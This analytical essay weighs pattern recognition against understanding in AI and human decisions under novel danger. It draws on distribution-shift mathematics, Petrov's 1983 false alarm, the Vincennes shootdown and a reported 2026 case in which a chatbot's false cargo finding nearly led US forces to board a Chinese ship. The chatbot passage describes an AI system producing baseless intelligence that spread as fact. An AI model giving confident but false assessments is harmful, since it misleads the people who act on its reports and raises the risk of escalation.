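# Pattern recognition versus understanding in novel, high-stakes situations

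## What the claim says and what would test it

Pattern recognition means responding to a new input based on its similarity to earlier inputs. Understanding has no agreed definition, but a workable one is having a model of how a situation works that is good enough to predict what would happen if part of it changed. People who write about artificial intelligence (AI) in weapons, cars and hospitals often contrast the two. They argue that machine-learning systems, which get their behaviour from examples instead of hand-written rules, only recognise patterns, while people understand and also feel dread and pity. They conclude that in a danger nobody has met before, a person and a machine will act differently, and the person will probably act better.

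There are three claims in that argument:

1. Learned systems respond to a new case by its likeness to past cases.
2. People facing the same case bring wider knowledge of how the situation works.
3. Emotion improves human choices in danger.

The three claims can be accepted or rejected separately. Someone could accept the claims about machines and knowledge and still think that fear ruins judgment. Even if all three are true, the conclusion needs further support, because a system that answers by similarity to past cases will often be right in a new case if the similarity it has learned is the one that matters.

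### The strongest versions

In Brookings' *How unchecked AI could trigger a nuclear war*, defence analyst Michael O'Hanlon asks what an AI system trained on the doctrine of the day would have done in three Cold War crises. In 1962, almost all of President Kennedy's advisers recommended air strikes on the Soviet positions in Cuba, but Kennedy chose a naval quarantine and quiet bargaining with Moscow. In September 1983, the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov judged a missile warning to be false. That November, during the NATO exercise Able Archer, Soviet leaders saw dummy warheads being loaded onto aircraft and readied real ones. Leonard Perroots, a US Air Force general, realised what was happening and advised his superiors not to respond in kind. O'Hanlon thinks a machine might have started a nuclear war in all three cases, where people showed "thoughtfulness and compassion". He also concedes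 that "very good AI" might have recognised the case for restraint, perhaps better than some humans would have, and that humans will not always show restraint.

The concession is larger than it looks, because Kennedy's advisers were also people with emotions and plenty of wider knowledge, and most of them wanted the air strikes. O'Hanlon's Cuban case therefore compares one unusual man with a doctrine that most people around him shared. O'Hanlon also traces Kennedy's caution to his combat experience in the Second World War and the failed Bay of Pigs landing the year before, so Kennedy too was learning from past cases, though from few and vivid ones. No machine took part in any of the three crises, so the machine's half of the comparison is a guess, as O'Hanlon more or less admits.

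Shanahan (2025), a retired US Air Force general, takes a firmer position in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*. He lists causal reasoning, contextual understanding, common sense, emotional awareness and moral judgment as things that machines cannot replicate, though he grants in the same passage that humans will always be highly fallible. He offers the list as a conviction, without experimental evidence, and it groups together abilities that could be tested separately.

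Missy Cummings, an engineer and former US Navy fighter pilot, makes a more technical argument in *Rethinking the Maturity of Artificial Intelligence in Safety-Critical Settings* (2021). She separates bottom-up reasoning, which builds a picture of the world from sensor data, from top-down reasoning, in which expectation fills in what the sensors miss. When snow half covers a lane marking, a driver sees the visible part and infers the rest. Machine learning, she argues, does only the bottom-up half. She arranges driving on a ladder of rising uncertainty:

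- skill, such as keeping in lane;
- rules, such as stopping at a stop sign;
- knowledge, such as recognising a stop sign half hidden by leaves;
- expertise, such as deciding what to do when several signs conflict.

Learned systems do well on the bottom rung if the sensors work. She says they struggle on the higher rungs because they "lack any sense of causality". Collecting more pictures of leafy stop signs fixes only that problem, and she doubts that anyone can fix every unusual case this way.

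Her position has hardly changed since. In *What Self-driving Car Operations Can Teach Us about Incorporating AI into Weapons* (2026) she writes that pattern recognition approximates reasoning but "is not actual reasoning". Some of the paper's evidence on language models (systems trained to predict text, and usually trained further to answer questions and carry out tasks) comes from tests of GPT-4, which dates from 2023, so those results are weak evidence about models several generations newer. Her evidence from the roads is harder to dismiss, though it has to be weighed against the record of Waymo, a driverless-taxi company. According to Noema's *Why We Demand Perfect Machines Yet Tolerate Human Carnage*, Waymo's cars had 94% fewer crashes causing serious injury or worse than human drivers on the same roads. That record doesn't strictly conflict with her evidence, because it is an average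 over mostly ordinary miles, and a fleet could achieve it while handling the rare strange event worse than a person would.

### Two replies

One reply is that people match patterns too. People can correctly state the rule for telling odd numbers from even ones, yet they often mistake 798 for odd, and many who classify it correctly still call it "less even" than 400. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (Studdiford and Lupyan, 2026) cites that finding and reports experiments in which people and language models made similar mistakes on everyday problems. Experts also rely on similarity. Psychologists who study fire commanders describe recognition-primed decisions, in which an officer recognises a situation as typical and mentally checks the first action that comes to mind.

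This reply counts against the view that people reason consistently from principles, but it does not show that they lack models of how things work. A person may have a good model and use it unreliably, as Studdiford and Lupyan themselves suggest. The fire commander's mental check also looks very much like using a model to predict what will happen.

The other reply is that large models learn more than surface patterns, because representing what a text is about helps a model predict it. Studdiford and Lupyan list studies that found structured representations of colour, space and the state of a game inside language models, though nobody had built them in. Their own analysis also found abstract representations, but the models' humanlike answers came from representations tied to specific content. So a system can hold an abstract representation without its answers depending on it, and the reply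 needs evidence that they do, as well as evidence that the representation exists.

In a 2022 survey of 480 researchers working on language processing, 51% agreed that a model trained only on text could in principle understand language in some non-trivial sense, and 49% disagreed.

### How a system learns, and what its accuracy is worth

The phrase "likeness to past cases" is vague until one looks at how the learning works. Take a classifier for photographs. Let x be the pixel values of a picture and y the correct label. A distribution P fixes how often each combination of x and y turns up, and when the developers draw their examples from P, it is the training distribution: the range and frequency of cases from which the system learns. The developers collect n examples and pick a flexible function f, nowadays usually a neural network, with a great many adjustable numbers inside it. A loss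 ℓ scores each answer, say 0 for right and 1 for wrong. Training adjusts the numbers to make the average loss small:

(1/n) · Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

This average stands in for the quantity the developers care about, the expected loss over everything P could produce:

R_P(f) = E_P[ℓ(f(x), y)]

(Real training uses a smoother loss than right-or-wrong, because the procedure needs a slope to follow. The logic is the same.)

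Developers then measure accuracy on a test set of examples they held back from training. Those examples also come from P, so a large enough test set gives a good estimate of accuracy under P. Stadelmann, Merkt and Barr (2026), in *The stochastic nature of machine learning and its implications for high-consequence AI*, point out that developers then apply this estimate to future data, assuming it will resemble the training data. Where training examples were sparse, little guided the fit, but the function still returns an answer, and by default nothing marks that answer as a guess. Methods for estimating the uncertainty exist, but commercial systems often lack them.

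The system may also meet cases from another distribution, Q. Researchers call the difference between P and Q a distribution shift, and they call inputs that differ systematically from the training cases out-of-distribution. The system's error under Q is R_Q(f) = E_Q[ℓ(f(x), y)], which averages over different cases in different proportions, and nothing in the training pushed it down. If answers are scored only as right or wrong, the error rates under P and Q can differ by no more than the largest gap between the probabilities that P and Q give to any one event. The accuracy measured under P therefore carries over to Q when that gap is tiny, but guarantees almost nothing about accuracy under Q when it is large.

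*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky et al., 2019) gives the now-standard illustration. Most photographs of cows show green pasture and most photographs of camels show desert, so a network can do well by separating green landscapes from beige ones and ignoring the animal. Suppose there are as many cows as camels, 95% of the animals in the training data stand on their usual ground, and the classifier uses only the background.

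| Photograph | Training data, per 1,000 | Random backgrounds, per 1,000 | Background-only answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cow on grass | 475 | 250 | right |
| Camel on sand | 475 | 250 | right |
| Cow on sand | 25 | 250 | wrong |
| Camel on grass | 25 | 250 | wrong |

The classifier is right 95% of the time in training. When the backgrounds are random, its accuracy falls to 50%, the same as chance. This 45-point drop equals the full gap between the two distributions, which is the largest drop the bound allows. A held-out test set would not have revealed the problem, because accuracy on it would also have been 95%.

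Relying on the background can be the best strategy in training, even for a classifier that can also see the animal's shape. Suppose shape gave the right answer 90% of the time on any background. A learner that weighed the two cues perfectly would still side with the background whenever they disagreed, because odds of 19 to 1 beat odds of 9 to 1 (provided the cues err independently). With random backgrounds, that ideal learner's accuracy would fall to 50%, while a cruder one that used only shape would stay at 90%. The ideal learner would fail because its developers set the wrong problem, even though it solved that problem correctly.

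A shortcut is a cue, like the background, that predicts the right answer in training but has no lasting connection with it. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) explains that background colour is an attractive shortcut because it is very easy to use and adds little training error. Models also use shortcuts where lives depend on the answer. *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (2020) cites a study by DeGrave and colleagues in which models built to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays relied on clues to where the images came from, not on disease in the lungs.

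One remedy, the method of Arjovsky and colleagues, uses data from several environments and tries to keep only the cues whose link with the label stays the same in all of them. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) notes that this requires the misleading cue to vary across the training environments while the real one stays constant. *Linear unit-tests for invariance discovery* (2021) contains a formal cows-and-camels problem in which the background matches the animal 95%, 97% and 99% of the time in three environments, and warns that methods of this kind may still rely on misleading features. *Out-of-Distribution Optimality of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2023) adds that nobody can calculate the worst error over all environments, including unseen ones, from the training environments alone. Somebody has to know beforehand what is likely to change, which is the kind of wider knowledge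 that, according to the argument, people have.

For nuclear decisions the gap between P and Q is the whole worry. Messmer (2025), in *What happens if AI goes nuclear?*, points out that nuclear crises are rare and depend heavily on context, so that little data on them exists, and a system trained on other crises may miss or misread the signals. (She also thinks that AI in early-warning systems could give leaders more time to decide, which would make a war by mistake less likely.)

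This mathematics shows only that good performance under distribution shift isn't guaranteed, but people who cite it often go on to predict failure. A classifier that happened to learn shape would still work on the beach. People have no guarantee either, because a pilot's or a president's experience is also a sample from particular circumstances, and usually a small sample. Distribution shift supports the claim about machines only when combined with evidence of what a given system learned in training.

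### What would count as understanding

That evidence needs a test for understanding, and high scores are a poor one. Mitchell and Krakauer (2022), in *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models*, describe how BERT, an early language model, came close to human performance on a reasoning test that involved picking which of two statements fitted an argument. A research group then noticed that words such as "not" helped to predict the right statement. When they rewrote the data so that those words no longer helped, BERT's performance fell to roughly that of random guessing.

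On their account, people have concepts in the form of causal mental models, which BERT lacked. These models let a person generalise from little data, reason about what would have happened otherwise, intervene to test a hypothesis, and explain the result to someone else. *Understanding Understanding* (2024) fairly criticises their survey for offering no definition of understanding and no way to evaluate it, and proposes judging understanding by answers and explanations across a chosen range of questions. Still, their account is enough to build a test on. If understanding means having a model that predicts what happens when parts of a situation change, then the answer should change when a tester alters something that matters and leaves the surface alone, and should stay the same when the tester alters only the surface.

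The background-only classifier fails in two ways. Its answer changes when a cow is moved from grass to sand, though the animal is the same, and it doesn't change when a camel replaces the cow on the grass. Most cases will be less clear-cut. Understanding in this sense comes in degrees and varies by subject, so a person can understand car engines but not missile radars.

Some philosophers would say that this test misses the point. John Searle, in "Minds, Brains, and Programs" (1980), imagined a man who knows no Chinese, shut in a room with an English rulebook for handling Chinese symbols. People outside pass in questions, and by following the rules he returns answers as good as a native speaker's. Searle concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding, because the man runs one and understands no Chinese. Critics answered that the understanding belongs to the whole system of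 man, rulebook and room. Behaviour alone can't settle who is right, because Searle stipulated perfect behaviour. The room would pass any test of changed parts and surfaces, and he would still say that it understands nothing. Someone deciding whether to rely on a machine in an emergency can mostly set Searle's question aside, but it matters to anyone asking whether a machine could feel pity.

Hubert Dreyfus is a more awkward case for the argument because he seems to support it. In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), he criticized the rule-based AI of his day and held that skilled people mostly don't consult rules. He argued that their bodies, needs and lifetime of background make the features that matter in a situation stand out. But in *Mind over Machine* (1986), written with his brother Stuart, people at the highest level of skill see what to do by similarity to situations they have met before.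 On that account, pattern recognition is the best that people do. If he is right, relying on similarity is not itself a defect, and a test should examine which similarities a system responds to. A network with no body and nothing to lose may group cases differently from a person, and would then err in different situations.

The claim about emotion needs a separate test because feelings can affect a decision in more than one way. Suppose an officer deciding whether to report an attack believes it is real with probability p. A false report would do harm C, and silence during a real attack would do harm S. To minimize expected harm, he should report only when p is greater than C / (C + S). If a false report is 99 times as bad as a missed attack, he needs to be more than 99% sure. Better knowledge of missiles and sensors makes p more accurate. Horror at killing millions increases C, which raises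 the threshold for reporting. Fear for his own life might lower the threshold, or it might increase p by making ambiguous signals look like missiles. A designer can program a high threshold into a machine that feels nothing, so restraint alone isn't evidence that emotion caused it. Testing the claim would require comparing people who have different feelings but the same facts in front of them.

### Why any such test is hard

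A situation that is new to a person may not be new to a language model. Developers train these models on almost all the text openly available on the internet, as Stadelmann and colleagues note, and that text includes accident reports, medical case studies and many accounts of Petrov's false alarm. A model tested on a fictional officer facing a similar alarm has, in effect, already seen the answer, which Petrov had not. If the model chooses restraint, that choice may be evidence of what was in its training data and only weak evidence of its judgment.

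A model can also fail on a question that people find easy. Stadelmann and colleagues describe a model that received an altered version of an old riddle. In the original, a surgeon cannot operate on a boy because he is the surgeon's son. The boy's father is elsewhere, so the listener is meant to realise that the surgeon is the boy's mother. The altered version states that the surgeon is the boy's father, then asks what the surgeon is to the boy. The model answered that the surgeon is the mother. For the model, this version was a rare case among many near-copies with a different answer.

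Testers usually can't be sure that a question is new to the model being tested, because most developers of leading models do not publish their training data. Writing new questions helps, as does altering old ones and checking whether the score drops, but neither method rules out a hidden regularity that the new questions share with the old. Mitchell and Krakauer suspect that for the largest models, any test may contain statistical patterns that allow near-perfect scores without humanlike understanding. They also ask whether using such patterns at that scale should still be called a "shortcut".

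Experiments also lack real stakes, since participants know that nobody will die. This may not matter much for the claims about likeness and knowledge, because a puzzle can probe a person's model of a situation without frightening anyone. But it makes the claim about emotion nearly impossible to test this way, because a simulation removes the emotion whose effect the tester wants to measure. Shanahan calls wargames and tabletop exercises "crucial, yet insufficient", arguing that no current simulation captures the complexity of a nuclear command system in a real crisis.

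Simulation also misleads about machines, even though they feel no fear in either setting, so far as anyone can show. The two most common kinds of driverless-car crash in California in 2023 involved braking for obstacles that probably weren't there and misjudging the unexpected actions of others. Developers had not anticipated either kind, and Cummings reports that both came to light only once the cars were on real streets. A simulation's designer also chooses the model's job. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) argues that researchers and policymakers have fixated on AI launching nuclear weapons and neglect more realistic threats. How a model plays a head of state in an exercise is weak evidence about how it would do the less dramatic jobs that militaries are more likely to give it, such as sorting sensor data or drafting assessments for a human commander.

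## False alarms that people had to judge in 1983, 1988 and 2026

Like most articles about AI and nuclear weapons, O'Hanlon's discusses Stanislav Petrov, who in the usual telling saw through a machine's false alarm in 1983. Engineers wrote the Soviet warning system's rules by hand, so its mistake is no direct evidence about systems that learn from examples. The same is true of the radar system aboard the USS Vincennes, the American cruiser whose crew shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. Only the spring 2026 event involved a learned system. According to CNN, a chatbot's mistake about a ship's cargo brought US forces close to boarding a Chinese vessel. The two older events are still useful because each required people to judge an alarming and unfamiliar signal, and the results were opposite.

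### Petrov and the five missiles

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Petrov was the duty officer at Serpukhov-15, a bunker near Moscow that received data from satellites monitoring American missile fields. A false alarm was more dangerous than usual that month because Soviet forces had shot down a Korean airliner on 1 September, killing 269 people, and the United States was about to deploy new nuclear missiles in Europe.

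The BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* (2013) draws on an interview with Petrov thirty years after the 1983 alarm. A siren howled and a screen showed the word "launch". The system gave the alert its highest reliability rating. A minute later it registered a second missile, then three more, and the computers changed the alert to "missile strike". Petrov's job was to report any strike to the military leadership. He says he sat still for a few seconds and then could not move to pick up the phone. In the Sun Journal he describes a stupor and "legs of cotton", until his sense of duty took over. About 120 technicians and officers had jumped up to look at him, and he shouted at them to sit down and work. He then called headquarters and reported a malfunction. He knew he had been right when nothing had exploded twenty-three minutes later.

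Sunlight reflecting off clouds produced the five "launches", as Forden, Podvig and Postol explained in *False alarm, nuclear danger* (2000). The satellites viewed the missile fields at a shallow angle so that a rocket's hot exhaust would stand out against black space. That night, the sun, high clouds and a satellite lined up so that reflected sunlight appeared where a rocket's exhaust would, with similar brightness.

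Petrov gave several reasons for doubting the alarm:

- There were too few missiles. Sweeney (2022), in *Alert showed 5 US nukes inbound*, quotes him saying that people don't start a war with only five.
- Other operators who were watching for missiles told him they had registered none, though his instructions put the computer readouts first.
- The alert had passed 28 or 29 levels of checks, and he doubted that a real one could have passed them all in those circumstances.
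- The system was new. According to Russia Matters' *Nuclear Near Miss* (2018), it entered service in late 1982 before it was fully ready. Petrov knew this well, because he was a software engineer who spent most of his time adjusting its programs.

In a 2016 interview reported in GBH's *The unsung Soviet officer who averted nuclear war* (2017), he also insisted that he had gone more by gut feeling than by logic. He had told himself that he would not cause a third world war, and he sensed that the people across the ocean were like him and probably did not want one. Yet he also called those minutes "beyond emotion".

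Writers tend to attribute Petrov's decision to either instinct or reasoning, depending on which suits them. Kania (2018), in *The Critical Human Element in the Machine Age of Warfare*, gives both explanations, attributing the decision to "a guess and gut instinct" and, a few paragraphs later, to his understanding that a real strike would be massive. The two explanations may describe the same thing. An engineer who has worked on a program for months may sense that its output looks wrong before he can say why, much as a fire commander recognises a bad fire. If so, Petrov's gut feeling was expert pattern recognition, and the reasons he gave later explained what it was based on. Nobody can check this now, because all these accounts come from interviews given many years afterwards. After telling the story hundreds of times, Petrov may have remembered his retellings better than the night itself.

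### Did he disobey, and did it matter?

The BBC calls Petrov's decision a breach of his instructions. But Petrov said that no rule limited how long he could think before reporting, and his commander, General Yuri Votintsev, later described his actions as correct. Petrov's reprimand was for mistakes in the logbook.

Accounts also disagree about what his superiors knew. GBH says he recorded a malfunction instead of notifying the chain of command, while the BBC says he phoned headquarters to report one. According to *Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment* (2001), a reprint of the article by Forden and colleagues, the system had already forwarded the alert automatically. If so, Petrov could not have withheld the warning and could only tell his superiors what he thought of it.

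How close the world came to war depends on what those people would have done. Podvig argues that at least three layers of assessment stood above Petrov's command centre, and that Soviet planners meant to retaliate only after warheads had exploded on their territory. In 2006 Russia's mission to the United Nations said that no decision to use nuclear weapons could rest on a single system. But Bruce Blair, an American expert on nuclear command, said the Soviet state was on hair-trigger alert that autumn, and he expected that leaders with a couple of minutes to decide would have retaliated.

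The Russian mission had an obvious interest in sounding reassuring, and Blair was predicting how frightened men would behave in a situation they never faced. Podvig's account of the planning is the most specific of the three, but people who panic don't always follow plans. The claim that Petrov "saved the world" is therefore unproven. There is good evidence that he judged an ambiguous warning correctly under extreme pressure, which is what matters for comparing people with machines.

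### How far the number of missiles goes

His best-known reason, that a real attack would be larger, can do a great deal of work without any emotion at all. Bayes' rule shows how much. It gives the odds of an attack after new evidence as the odds before it, multiplied by how much better an attack explains that evidence than a false alarm does:

P(attack | five) / P(false alarm | five) = [P(attack) / P(false alarm)] × [P(five | attack) / P(five | false alarm)]

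Suppose, using invented numbers, that on any given night in the autumn of 1983 the chance of an American attack was 1 in 10,000 and the chance that the new system would raise a false alarm was 1 in 1,000. When the siren sounds, the odds of a real attack are 1 to 10. Suppose also that only 1% of real attacks would begin with about five missiles, but half of all false alarms would show about that many. A count of about five is then 50 times more likely in a false alarm than in a real attack, so the odds of an attack fall to 1 to 500, a probability of about 0.2%.

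The result depends on the inputs. In every row of this table, half of all false alarms show about five missiles.

| Odds of attack to false alarm, before counting missiles | Share of real attacks that would start with about five | Probability of attack after counting |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10 | 1% | 0.2% |
| 1 to 1 | 1% | 2% |
| 1 to 10 | 20% | 4% |
| 1 to 1 | 20% | 29% |
| 50 to 1 | 1% | 50% |

An officer who thought war quite likely could still dismiss the alarm if he was sure that nobody would attack with only five missiles. He would have much less reason to dismiss it if he thought a small first salvo was plausible, perhaps one meant to kill the leadership or disable communications.

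The calculation requires no fear or pity, and a programmer could put it into a machine. The 1% figure, however, has to come from a model of what an attacker wants, because there had been no nuclear missile attacks to base it on. Five missiles would leave most of the Soviet arsenal intact and invite a devastating reply, so a rational attacker would send hundreds. This is understanding in the sense used here, a prediction from how the situation works, and it supports the claim that wider knowledge helps in a new danger. But the Sun Journal mentions that the number five didn't fit Petrov's training, so he may have been applying a lesson that someone else had worked out and taught him.

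His other reasons are harder to quantify. Intercontinental missiles take roughly half an hour to arrive, and ground radar cannot detect them until they rise above the horizon. The radars were therefore likely to show nothing in the first few minutes whether or not an attack had begun, so the lack of a radar signal should barely have changed the odds. The 28 or 29 checks the alarm passed are an even odder reason to doubt it, because passing a check normally makes an alarm more credible. Passing them all counts against the alarm only if a real launch would usually fail at least one check, and only a person who knew how the system usually behaved could judge that.

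Operators of a learned system may not be able to reason like that. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023) points out that people normally don't know how an AI system reaches its conclusions, so they cannot be certain its assessment is correct.

Petrov's own estimate was 50-50, and he told the BBC that he was never absolutely sure the alert was false. To end at 50-50 after giving full weight to the number of missiles, he would have had to start at 50 to 1 in favour of an attack, as in the table's last row. More likely he wasn't calculating, or he gave the number less weight at the time than he did in later interviews.

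If the odds of a real attack were 50-50, the rule given earlier makes silence right only if a false report would do more harm than a missed attack. Petrov's refusal to be the cause of a world war could have settled his choice at those odds, and this is the best case for giving emotion some of the credit. But if Podvig is right that the Soviet Union planned to retaliate after absorbing a strike, a late warning would have done it relatively little harm, and someone weighing the harms without emotion would also have stayed silent.

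A learned system might have rejected the clouds that the hand-written one classified as missiles. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes software that the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing for the US Space Force in 2024, which uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to judge whether it is a missile. Other proposed systems would compare a suspected launch with the infrared signatures of known missiles, or look for odd patterns in the readings that point to a faulty sensor. Whether any of these would have caught the 1983 error depends on whether their training data included sunlight at that angle. Agahi also separates detecting a launch from judging whether it is a threat, which takes political and military context that AI systems may lack. Designers could easily supply some of this context, such as the size of an attack, but it is hard to know in advance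 which context the next alarm will require.

### The alarms that people don't remember

The rule about large attacks would have done badly four years earlier. In the early hours of 9 November 1979, Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, was told by phone that the Soviet Union had launched 250 missiles (The Economist, 2012). Robert Gates, later director of the CIA, wrote that Brzezinski let his wife sleep because he thought everyone would be dead in half an hour (quoted by the National Security Archive). The alarm was false because somebody had loaded a training tape into the warning computers by mistake.

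Suppose that 90% of real attacks would involve at least 250 missiles, and only 10% of false alarms would show so many. With the same starting odds of 1 to 10, the probability of an attack rises to 47%. Applying the rule that cleared up the 1983 alarm therefore gives nearly even odds here. American officers identified this alarm as false by checking other sensors, which showed no missiles. People both caused and resolved it, so supporters and critics of human judgment could each cite it as evidence.

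Petrov is much better known than the duty officers of 1979, which points to a problem with using averted disasters as evidence. Suppose there have been five alarms in which a wrong judgment would have destroyed civilisation, and that people judge each one correctly 80% of the time. The chance of getting through all five is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. If people were right 99% of the time, the chance would be about 95%. In either case, anyone alive to write the history would see a perfect record. Philosophers disagree about how far survivors should discount such a record, but survival is weaker evidence of good judgment than it seems.

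The problem is smaller if mistakes were survivable, as they would have been in 1983 if the layers above Petrov had worked. Even then, the stories people retell are a poor sample. Nobody makes a film about a night when the computer was right and the officer believed it, or a night when several people followed a checklist and found the fault. And when a person judges wrongly and only hundreds die, the event is remembered as a tragedy or an accident rather than a failure of judgment. The officers who ordered the attack on the Korean airliner served in the same armed forces as Petrov, and they gave the order in the same tense month.

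Petrov's own view is awkward for the general argument that people are a safeguard against false alarms. He believed he was the only officer on his team with a civilian education, and that anyone else on shift would have raised the alarm. "They were lucky it was me," he told the BBC. If he was right, most people in his place would have failed, and his case shows only that one engineer who knew the system's weaknesses outperformed it.

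### The airliner that a crew took for a fighter

On 3 July 1988 the Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz. At 10:17 that morning Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus bound for Dubai, took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that the Iranian military also used. Seven minutes later the ship's captain, Will Rogers, fired two missiles at the plane. All 290 people on board died.

Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the US Navy's investigation, which reported later that summer. Recordings from the ship's Aegis system, which combines radar, computers and weapons control, showed an aircraft inside its commercial air corridor, climbing steadily from take-off and transmitting a civilian code. But the crew in the ship's combat centre had believed that an F-14 fighter was diving towards them.

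The investigation reconstructed how the crew came to believe the airliner was an F-14. Aircraft carry transponders, radios that answer a radar signal with an identifying code, and only military aircraft use Mode II codes. An operator reported a Mode II code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14s. It probably came from a military aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas, because he had left the equipment's range setting on the airport after the airliner moved away. Someone called out "F-14", and others repeated it. A crewman checked an airline timetable but missed the flight, which was 27 minutes late. The airliner did not answer radio warnings. As it came closer, a crew member called out falling altitudes, although the system was recording that it was climbing.

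Fogarty's team concluded that stress, fixation on the task and unconscious distortion of data may have played a major role. The crew had reason to expect an attack, because intelligence reports had warned of F-14s at Bandar Abbas, and a year earlier an Iraqi aircraft had hit the frigate USS Stark with two missiles, killing 37 sailors. The Vincennes was also in a gunfight, one of its guns had jammed, and it was turning hard. Rogers decided to fire less than four minutes after learning of the possible threat.

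An aircraft from a military airfield was heading towards the crew during a fight and not answering. They had not faced this combination before, and they judged it by its resemblance to the attack they had prepared for. They knew that airliners used Bandar Abbas, and somebody in the combat centre suggested that this might be one, which might have corrected their mistake. Fear seems to have made things worse. In terms of the calculation above, the crew reasonably began with high odds of an attack, then misread the evidence that should have lowered them.

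The captain of the USS Sides, a frigate nearby, followed the same aircraft and judged it not to be a threat, partly because of its course and because his ship had detected no fighter radar coming from it. His ship was not in the gunfight. One comparison can't isolate the effect of stress, but it shows that a person could read the situation correctly with the information available.

The recordings don't fit Kania's account of the Vincennes, in which the Aegis system wrongly identified the airliner as a fighter and the crew trusted it too much to challenge it. Her account would make the case the opposite of Petrov's. Fogarty found that Aegis had worked as designed, and that Rogers might not have fired if the system's data had been his only source of tactical information.

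The Navy was investigating itself, and its published report was not candid about everything. In 1992 Admiral William Crowe, who was chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff in 1988, acknowledged that the Vincennes had been inside Iranian waters. But the finding about altitude rests on recorded data, and information from the Sides supports it. Kania has better evidence when she blames the complexity of the user interface. The large displays did not show altitude, so a crew member had to call up the figures on a smaller screen and compare successive readings to tell whether the aircraft was rising. The investigators recommended changing this.

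An automatic system would not necessarily have spared the airliner. One that checked only altitude and the civilian code would not have fired, but one set to fire on any unidentified aircraft that approached from a military airfield during a battle and did not reply to warnings would have killed the same people faster.

### The cargo that a chatbot misidentified

Lillis and Cohen (2026) first reported the story of the Chinese ship for CNN on 18 September, in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. Their sources were four unnamed people familiar with the incident. Neither the Pentagon nor the command responsible had confirmed the story.

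According to The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot's false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war*, which follows CNN's account closely, the sequence went like this:

1. During the war with Iran, a Special Operations Command analyst had intelligence about a Chinese ship's manifest, the list of what it was carrying. It came from the command's Pacific branch in Hawaii.
2. The analyst put this information into a chatbot, along with secret intercepts and public information.
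3. The chatbot wrongly identified the cargo as components of a nuclear weapons programme.
4. The analyst used AI again, this time to turn the finding into an intelligence report, and the report spread through the military.
5. Armed personnel prepared to board the ship, and military aircraft took off.
6. Officials looked more closely at the intelligence, found the error and called the boarding off.

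One source called the report "entirely false". News accounts differ on some points. Hindustan Times' *How AI 'almost started a war' between US and China* says the chatbot itself combined public information with secret intercepts, while The Indian Express says the analyst supplied both. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026), an agency report, attributes "entirely false" and "almost started a war" to the same person, while The Indian Express attributes them to two. The headline of TechRadar's *'It almost started a war'* says the ship carried nuclear arms, but the sources mentioned only components.

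The gaps in the story matter more than these discrepancies. Nobody has reported what the ship was carrying, where it was bound, or whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product. Keating (2026) notes in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* that it is also unclear exactly how the analyst used the AI and how officials discovered the mistake. TechRadar adds that there is no information about what checks the report went through, or whether the analyst knew that the chatbot had misread the cargo. The claim that boarding the ship would have led to a war is one source's opinion.

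Without the manifest, outsiders cannot tell what kind of error the chatbot made. It may have mistaken an industrial part for a similar one used in enriching uranium, which is the kind of error the argument about machines predicts, though many human inspectors would also find that case hard. Or it may have made a claim with no basis in the documents. The model the analyst used also matters, since The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* notes that older, lower-end chatbots are especially prone to false results.

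The claim needed checking even if the chatbot was usually right. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 1 cargo ship in 10,000 in the region carries nuclear components, and that the chatbot always flags such ships but also flags 1 harmless ship in 100. Out of 10,000 ships, it would flag about 101, of which about 100 would be harmless. A flag would be more likely to be correct if the analyst already had good reason to suspect the ship, but nobody has reported whether this analyst did.

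The second use of AI may have done as much damage as the first. A chatbot's answer is recognizable on a screen, but once it was formatted as a standard intelligence report, later readers had less reason to ask where it came from. Petrov knew the warning system and saw its alarm directly, while the people preparing to board the ship apparently saw a finished conclusion. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer who now directs a wargaming programme at Stanford, told Keating that bad intelligence officers have always failed to question where their data came from, but that AI makes it much easier to be confident while seeing less of the source.

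A human check caught the error, but only when aircraft were already in the air. One success is also weak evidence of how often such checks work. One source told CNN that similar fabrications have turned up elsewhere in the intelligence agencies, and any that nobody caught would not be counted.

### Automation bias

Keating calls the ship incident a textbook example of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output and overlook evidence against it. That is plausible, but it assumes the analyst overlooked evidence against the chatbot's answer, which has not been reported.

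*Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) reports an experiment that shows how strong the tendency can be. Students monitored instruments in a simulated flying task, some with an automated aid that was usually right and some without one. When the aid failed to mention an event, the students using it responded correctly about 59% of the time, compared with about 97% for students without it on the same events. When the aid recommended something that the instruments contradicted, students followed it about 65% of the time, although they had been told that the instruments were reliable.

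*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2024) reports an experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries, a far larger sample than in the study of students monitoring a simulated cockpit. The hypotheses and analysis were preregistered. Participants had to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile, which is closer to a military task. Some received advice from a human analyst and others from an AI system, and the researchers varied how thoroughly they said the adviser had been tested. They then measured whether participants changed their answers to match the advice.

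People with the least background in AI were slightly averse to relying on it, while those with a little knowledge relied on it too much. This overreliance levelled off among people with the most knowledge. Reliance also varied with the difficulty of the task and how competent the adviser was described as being.

The participants were members of the public with nothing at stake, so the size of the effect may not carry over to trained officers. But if a little familiarity is the risky amount, as the curve suggests, a military that gives everybody chatbots after brief training will put many people in the risky range. TechRadar reports that more than 1.3 million US defence personnel had used the department's GenAI.mil service within five months. Petrov would be at the high-familiarity end of the curve, since he helped to maintain the program he doubted.

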